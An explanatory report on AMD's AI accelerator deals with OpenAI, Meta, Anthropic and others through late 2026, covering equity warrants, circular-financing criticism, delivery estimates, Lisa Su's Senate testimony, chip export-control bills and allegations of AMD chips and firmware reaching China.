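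Meta's agreement of February 24, 2026, covers up to 6 gigawatts, the same as OpenAI's. The first gigawatt uses a custom accelerator based on AMD's MI450 design and tuned for Meta's workloads. Meta already had millions of AMD's Epyc processors in its data centers and had helped AMD develop Helios. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the deal an important step "as we diversify our compute", according to AMD (2026).

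Meta also received a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The conditions are similar to those of OpenAI's warrant. They include shipments rising from 1 gigawatt to 6, thresholds for AMD's share price, and technical and commercial milestones that Meta must meet before it can take the shares. If both warrants vested in full, OpenAI and Meta would together own 16.4% of AMD, and an investor who started with 1% would have 0.84%.

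In July 2026, AMD listed Microsoft among the companies deploying Helios, without giving a quantity. Under a deal made the same month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X accelerators, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic at a later date and will use Claude widely in its engineering.

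| Customer | Announced | Size | Start | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 6, 2025 | 6 GW, of which 1 GW is binding | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 accelerators at first | Third quarter of 2026 | None announced |
| Meta | February 24, 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
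| Microsoft | July 2026 | No figure in AMD's results | First racks running by November 2026 | None in AMD's results |
| Anthropic | July 22, 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First half of 2027 | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

### Why the equity runs in opposite directions

OpenAI and Meta get a stake in AMD, while AMD gets a stake in Anthropic. Timing probably explains much of the difference. In October 2025, AMD had never shipped a rack-scale system, while Nvidia had. A buyer who ordered gigawatts of Helios was taking a risk on an unproven machine, and AMD compensated for that risk with shares, which required no cash. By July 2026, Helios was in production and AMD's stock was worth far more, so giving away another 160 million shares would have been expensive. Boardroom Alpha, a data firm that republished the Meta filing, valued AMD at $850 billion, or about $520 a share, at some point after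 its annual meeting in May 2026.

The customers also have different financial needs. Meta can pay for chips out of its advertising profits, so its warrant works mainly as a volume discount. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise outside money to build data centers. Anthropic gets cash from an investment, but OpenAI gets nothing from its warrant until the first gigawatt has arrived.

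The two arrangements also carry different risks in a downturn. If demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI and Meta would stop buying, AMD's share price would miss its targets, and most of the warrants would expire worthless. AMD would lose the sales but avoid issuing most of the shares. With Anthropic, it could lose both the sales and its investment. According to its quarterly filing, AMD had $12.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2026, so the full $5 billion investment would have taken about 40% of that.

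AMD is also reportedly discussing a lease guarantee for Anthropic, under which AMD would have to pay a data center's owner if Anthropic could not. The guarantee would help Anthropic get space on better terms and would cost AMD nothing at first, but any payment would come due when one of AMD's largest customers was in trouble.

The standard risk warnings in AMD's announcements have changed along with its deals. In the OpenAI announcement, AMD did not mention any risk that it might fail to meet guarantees it had given. In the Meta announcement four months later, it warned about its ability to meet its obligations under "guarantees and other commercial commitments", and by July it had added "leases" to the list. The warnings do not name any particular deal, but they suggest that AMD is taking on more of this kind of risk.

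### Are the suppliers paying for their own demand?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. A supplier gives a customer money or shares, the customer buys the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the sales as growth. Its share price rises, which makes any shares promised to customers more valuable and helps pay for the next order. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the customer would have bought with its own money. Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s. When many of those customers failed, the manufacturers lost both the loans and future orders.

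This criticism only partly applies to AMD's warrants. OpenAI cannot use its warrant to pay for the first gigawatt, because no shares vest until AMD has delivered it. Unlike Lucent's customers, OpenAI must first raise that money from someone other than its supplier.

The critics have a better case for the later gigawatts. OpenAI is allowed to sell its AMD shares once it receives them, and AMD agreed to help register them for sale. If OpenAI received the same number of shares for each of the six gigawatts, it would get about 27 million per gigawatt, worth about $14 billion at $520 a share. That is roughly the estimated price of another gigawatt of chips. Selling the shares from one gigawatt could therefore pay for most of the next, as long as AMD's share price held up. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution.

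AMD presents the same link as a strength. Su called the OpenAI agreement "a true win-win", and Hu said the structure of Meta's warrant "tightly aligns" the two companies. A customer that owns AMD shares has a reason to make AMD's hardware work, and OpenAI and Meta both have engineers who can fix software that AMD has struggled with. But the shares also give both companies a reason to keep ordering while AMD's stock is high, which worries the critics.

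Su gave her most direct answer about customers' finances on the November call, when, according to Kovar, she said AMD had "good visibility into 2027 land, power, shelves". Knowing which building a rack is going to is some evidence that the order is real, since customers don't reserve power for chips they don't expect to install. But she did not explain where customers would get the money.

The financing of OpenAI's AMD chips extends to TensorWave, a small cloud company that runs only AMD accelerators. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported on November 16 that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of MI455X capacity over six years. OpenAI is renting the computing power, so TensorWave has to find the money for the chips. TensorWave has 35 megawatts installed today and plans to have more than 450 by early 2028, according to *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD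 Plan* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). AMD's venture arm helped lead TensorWave's $100 million funding round in 2025, so AMD is a shareholder in TensorWave and could also provide shares to OpenAI.

### What AMD had delivered by December 2026

AMD has kept its modest promises for 2026. It said it would begin deploying the first gigawatts for OpenAI and Meta in the second half of the year, but gave no date for finishing them. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online by early November, though Meta was still testing early systems, according to a Reuters report that 박 cites. Anthropic's main deployment is due to start in 2027.

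*AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that OpenAI would deploy Helios on a massive scale from late 2026 and speed up through 2027. The scale still appeared small, judging by AMD's revenue. In the third quarter, accelerator sales to all customers, including sales of older chips, were at most $4.3 billion, or about 0.3 gigawatts at $14 billion a gigawatt. AMD forecasts total fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion. If its other businesses stay at their third-quarter level of about $4.8 billion, data centers will bring in about $12 billion. A little over half of that would come from accelerators, equivalent to another 0.5 gigawatts or so.

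On these estimates, all of AMD's customers together would receive less than 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Even at $10 billion a gigawatt, the total would be about 1.1 gigawatts, split among at least five buyers. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have its full first gigawatt by the end of the year, and the first tranche of either warrant is just as unlikely to have vested. TensorWave cannot speed this up, since its first megawatt for OpenAI is not due until 2027. Nexithon Technologies notes that the companies have not disclosed whether TensorWave's capacity counts toward the 6 gigawatts, although the warrant allows purchases through third parties.

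The main test of these deals will come in 2027, when AMD plans to deploy about 3 gigawatts for all its customers. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have announced up to 14 gigawatts between them. OpenAI may need less from AMD than it expected in 2025, because it is building its own accelerators, and it has no binding obligation to buy beyond the first gigawatt. AMD will still earn some revenue from OpenAI's accelerators, because OpenAI chose AMD's Epyc processors to run alongside its first custom chips.

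### World Labs and Taalas

AMD has also agreed to buy two AI companies and expects to complete both purchases by the end of 2026. One of them, Taalas, designs chips that run models with very little delay. It builds a model's weights into the chip, so the chip does not have to fetch them from memory for every token. But each chip can run only one model, while an Instinct accelerator can run any.

World Labs develops AI models of three-dimensional space and the physical world. Its co-founder and chief executive, Fei-Fei Li, will become AMD's chief scientist. She will lead AMD's AI model research and help decide what its future hardware should do. Su told analysts that World Labs would help AMD understand better where frontier models are heading, 东方财富网 reported.

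After the purchase, AMD would own a model developer while selling chips to much larger ones. World Labs does not work on the chatbots and coding agents that bring in most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so those companies have little reason to see it as a rival yet. But they share their plans with AMD years in advance so that it can design chips to suit them, and they might share less if AMD's models became more similar to theirs.

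## What Su and AMD have said on AI policy and the control of chips, 2023 to 2026

Su gave her fullest public account of AMD's policy views on May 8, 2025, when she testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. The other witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. In her prepared statement, *Testimony for the Record* (Su, 2025), she named five priorities: faster building, open ecosystems, domestic chip production, talent, and a balance between national security and foreign sales.

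Su later answered senators' questions in writing, and the Senate Commerce Committee printed her replies in its hearing record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Many of the replies refer to AMD in the third person and describe its compliance procedures in detail, so policy staff probably drafted them. They are better evidence of the company's position than of Su's own opinions.

### What Su asked the Senate for

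Su wanted hardware, software and models from different vendors to work together. This would benefit AMD by making it easier for developers to leave Nvidia's CUDA. In the written answers she also argued, on security grounds, that the country should not depend on a few companies or platforms for AI if its military and critical infrastructure come to rely on it. AMD's open-source ROCm fits this position, but Helios fits less well because AMD supplies the accelerators, processors and networking in each rack.

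Su asked for more American capacity to make and package chips. AMD was among the first customers for advanced chips from TSMC's new factory in Arizona, but most advanced packaging still takes place in Asia, and an accelerator built from chiplets can't be used until it is packaged. Su also asked for tax incentives and refundable research credits for chip design. These credits would go to companies such as AMD, while factory subsidies go to companies such as TSMC and Intel.

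Asked about tariffs, Su said that building leading-edge factories would take years and that no single location could make all the world's chips. In July 2025 she told Bloomberg that chips from Arizona would cost AMD between 5% and 20% more, and she defended the expense on the grounds that it would make supply more reliable.

On talent, she made conventional requests for more science education, continued federal research funding, and immigration rules that attract AI specialists. She wrote that the US was short of researchers with doctorates, engineers who can apply AI in fields such as medicine, and chip specialists.

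Su told Senator John Fetterman that the industry should work with utilities so that households do not pay for the growth of data centers. She also wrote that "Every generation of AI hardware must be significantly more energy efficient than the last." Whether AMD has achieved this depends on which chips and number formats are compared. Its MI355X, launched a month after the hearing, has only 2% or 3% more peak 8-bit speed per watt than the MI300X of 2023. The slower MI350X, rated at about 1,000 watts, has about a third more. Running at 4 bits roughly doubles the speed of both newer chips. In June 2025 AMD set a goal of making its racks 20 times as energy efficient by 2030 as in 2024, which would take gains of about 65% a year.

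### The AI diffusion rule

Su's fifth priority concerned the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The US and 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries fell in between, and each had a cap on its imports. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models.

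The standard cap through 2027 was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, enough for about 38,000 MI300Xs, which together would draw roughly 28 megawatts. Governments could negotiate a higher cap, and large data-center operators could apply for separate allowances.

Su warned the senators that if foreign partners could not get American technology, they would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time." She asked for clear and consistent rules, written in closer consultation with industry, but did not ask the senators to repeal the rule. She had little reason to press harder, because the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had opened the hearing by saying that President Trump planned to rescind it. Smith wanted the government to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centers, and he listed Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and Saudi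 Arabia among the countries affected.

The Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule. On the same day, AMD and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans to spend up to $10 billion on 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years. Even if half of that power went to cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about nine times as much as the standard cap allowed for the whole country. AMD still needed licenses to ship accelerators to Saudi Arabia, but the national limit no longer applied. In November 2025, AMD, Humain and Cisco announced a joint venture to build up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

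The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included much of what Su had requested, such as exports of American AI systems to allies, support for open models and faster permits for data centers. In the plan, the administration also told agencies to explore ways to verify where advanced chips are, an idea that much of the chip industry resisted.

China is a larger market for AMD than its accelerator sales there suggest. China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026) puts AMD's 2025 billings to customers in China and Hong Kong at about $7.75 billion, or 22.4% of its revenue. The $390 million of MI308 sales in the fourth quarter was only 5% of that, so most of the business must be in other products. By September 2026, AMD was concentrating in China on AI PCs, devices that run AI locally, software developers and universities, according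 to DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026). This strategy follows Su's argument for getting other countries to build on American technology, and it relies on chips that mostly need no export license.

### Bills to control chips directly

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three chip-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one lawmakers needed to attach the bills, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. None of the three bills was law as of December 4.

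| Bill | Main effect | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defense bill |
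| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority over buyers in China | Removed from the 2025 defense bill |

AMD's MI350 series competes with Blackwell, so the first bill's ban would probably cover it. Little would change at first, because the MI355X already faces a presumption of denial, but the Commerce Department could not lift a ban written into law. The MI325X, which AMD may already apply to sell in China, would face the 30-day review by Congress.

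The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from last year's defense bill. Faisal's account does not give a position for AMD. The January 2026 policy includes a weaker version of the requirement, making exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

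The Chip Security Act is the most direct attempt to govern AI through hardware. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways to check where a chip is, including data center inspections, company statements and a system that times the chip's replies. In that system, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and answering from another machine.

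The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which both AMD and Nvidia belong, opposed the bill in a March 2026 letter that called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the US to adopt its software for tracking processors. The association's letter is weak evidence of AMD's own view, since a trade group's members can disagree, as Nvidia's private comments suggest.

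Senator Brian Schatz asked Su what AMD was investing in hardware security research to keep its products out of the wrong hands. In her written reply, Su said that AMD reviews every order for export compliance, screens buyers against sanctions lists and collects sales records on indirect customers. She mentioned no security feature in the chips themselves. Such checks take place at the point of sale and reveal little about where a chip goes afterwards.

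Supporters of tracking point to smuggling as evidence that these checks are not enough. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. The estimate does not cover AMD's chips. They rely partly on customs statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them, so servers that pass through Malaysia appear only in China's figures. The gap includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 on some of these routes suggest AI systems.

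A tracking requirement would take time to come into effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a basic security mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman also objects that inspections would be "periodic" and not necessarily random, which would give smugglers time to hide chips. If the bill became law this month with the same deadlines, the department would have to require the basic mechanism by December 2027.

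### AI risk and limits on frontier models

AMD has said much less about the dangers of AI than about access to chips. In February 2024 it joined a consortium set up by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to support its new AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organizations joined, and membership did not commit AMD to any limit on AI development.

At the 2025 hearing, all four witnesses urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript*. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST's standards, however, Altman said he didn't think so, while Su answered "Yes", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). In her written answers, Su praised NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and suggested that NIST work with industry on standards for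 cybersecurity and for tracing where chips come from. She did not propose licensing AI models or limiting their capabilities.

Schatz also asked each company to name the greatest security threat from China's use of AI. Intrator named the blending of civilian and military technology. AMD replied that it was "not in a position to identify or prioritize national security threats" and would follow the export regulations. Leaving that judgment to the government is reasonable for a chip designer, but it is somewhat at odds with Su's request that the government consult industry more closely when it writes those regulations.

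Two of AMD's largest customers have since pledged to slow AI development. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to develop their systems more slowly, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump on September 29. AMD has a financial interest in how far such limits go because slower training could reduce demand for accelerators, though customers could still need more chips to run finished models. After these pledges, Su forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, so she evidently did not expect them to cut AMD's orders much.

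### The radio chips on sale in China

Two accusations in late 2026 tested AMD's statements about export compliance. Neither concerned its Instinct accelerators.

The first came in September from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, which had earlier criticized AMD's software. Patel wrote on social media that the government should investigate AMD for "treason" because a Chinese crowdfunding project was offering a system built on one of AMD's restricted chips. The chip, the XCZU47DR, comes from AMD's Xilinx business. It converts radio signals to digital data and back at billions of samples a second, which makes it useful in radar, satellite links and test equipment. Exporting it to China requires a license that the US government almost never grants, according to 凤凰网's *分析师向AMD开炮* (2026).

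Patel's case rested on price. The chip lists for $36,000, and American companies buying in volume pay about $4,000 to $5,000. Patel said the Chinese project had a quote of about $1,000. Authorized distributors in the US and Europe were quoting waits of 40 to 52 weeks, while the project promised delivery on November 6.

AMD denied selling or shipping the chips to any restricted region. According to Shilov (2026), *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*, the company blamed diversion and said it would report any illegal conduct it found and stop doing business with the company responsible. That explanation is plausible because Xilinx began volume production in 2020, and dozens or even hundreds of companies have bought chips from the family since. An exception in the rules also allows sales to businesses in many other countries, from which someone could send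 the chips on to China.

Patel produced no record of a sale by AMD, and the low price does not show that AMD was the seller. Smuggled goods in short supply usually cost more than legal ones, so a $1,000 quote could also mean surplus stock, parts taken from old equipment, counterfeits or an offer that nobody intended to honor. But the case does show a limit of the checks Su described to the Senate, because a distributor's sales records do not show where a chip goes when its first buyer resells it.

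### The firmware in IEIT's servers

Hunterbrook Media made the second accusation on November 19, in a report titled "AMD Has Its Own China Problem". An affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, had bet that AMD's shares would fall. The report concerned IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List in March 2025.

Hunterbrook found at least six newer versions of AMD's firmware in server updates that IEIT released after the listing, including one published on October 19, 2026. The firmware starts the processor, and a server cannot run without it. Hunterbrook also found files that were a 99.94% match at three other server makers: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. Kaytus's audited accounts name IEIT as its ultimate parent company, and IEIT once listed Aivres as a subsidiary.

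The files are good evidence that IEIT kept getting new AMD code, but they do not show who supplied it or whether the supplier had a license. *AMD Shares Plunge 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AMD rejected the allegations and that Hunterbrook conceded it could not prove an export violation. The code could have come from a specialist firmware company, as server makers' start-up code often does, or from one of IEIT's affiliates. A compliance system that reviews chip orders might miss either route.

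AMD's shares fell as much as 11% during the day, but the House committee released its chip-licensing records on the same date, so it is unclear how much of the fall was a reaction to Hunterbrook's findings.

The Chip Security Act would probably not have prevented either case. It covers only advanced AI chips, so it excludes the radio chip, and tracking a processor's location does not stop anyone from copying its firmware.
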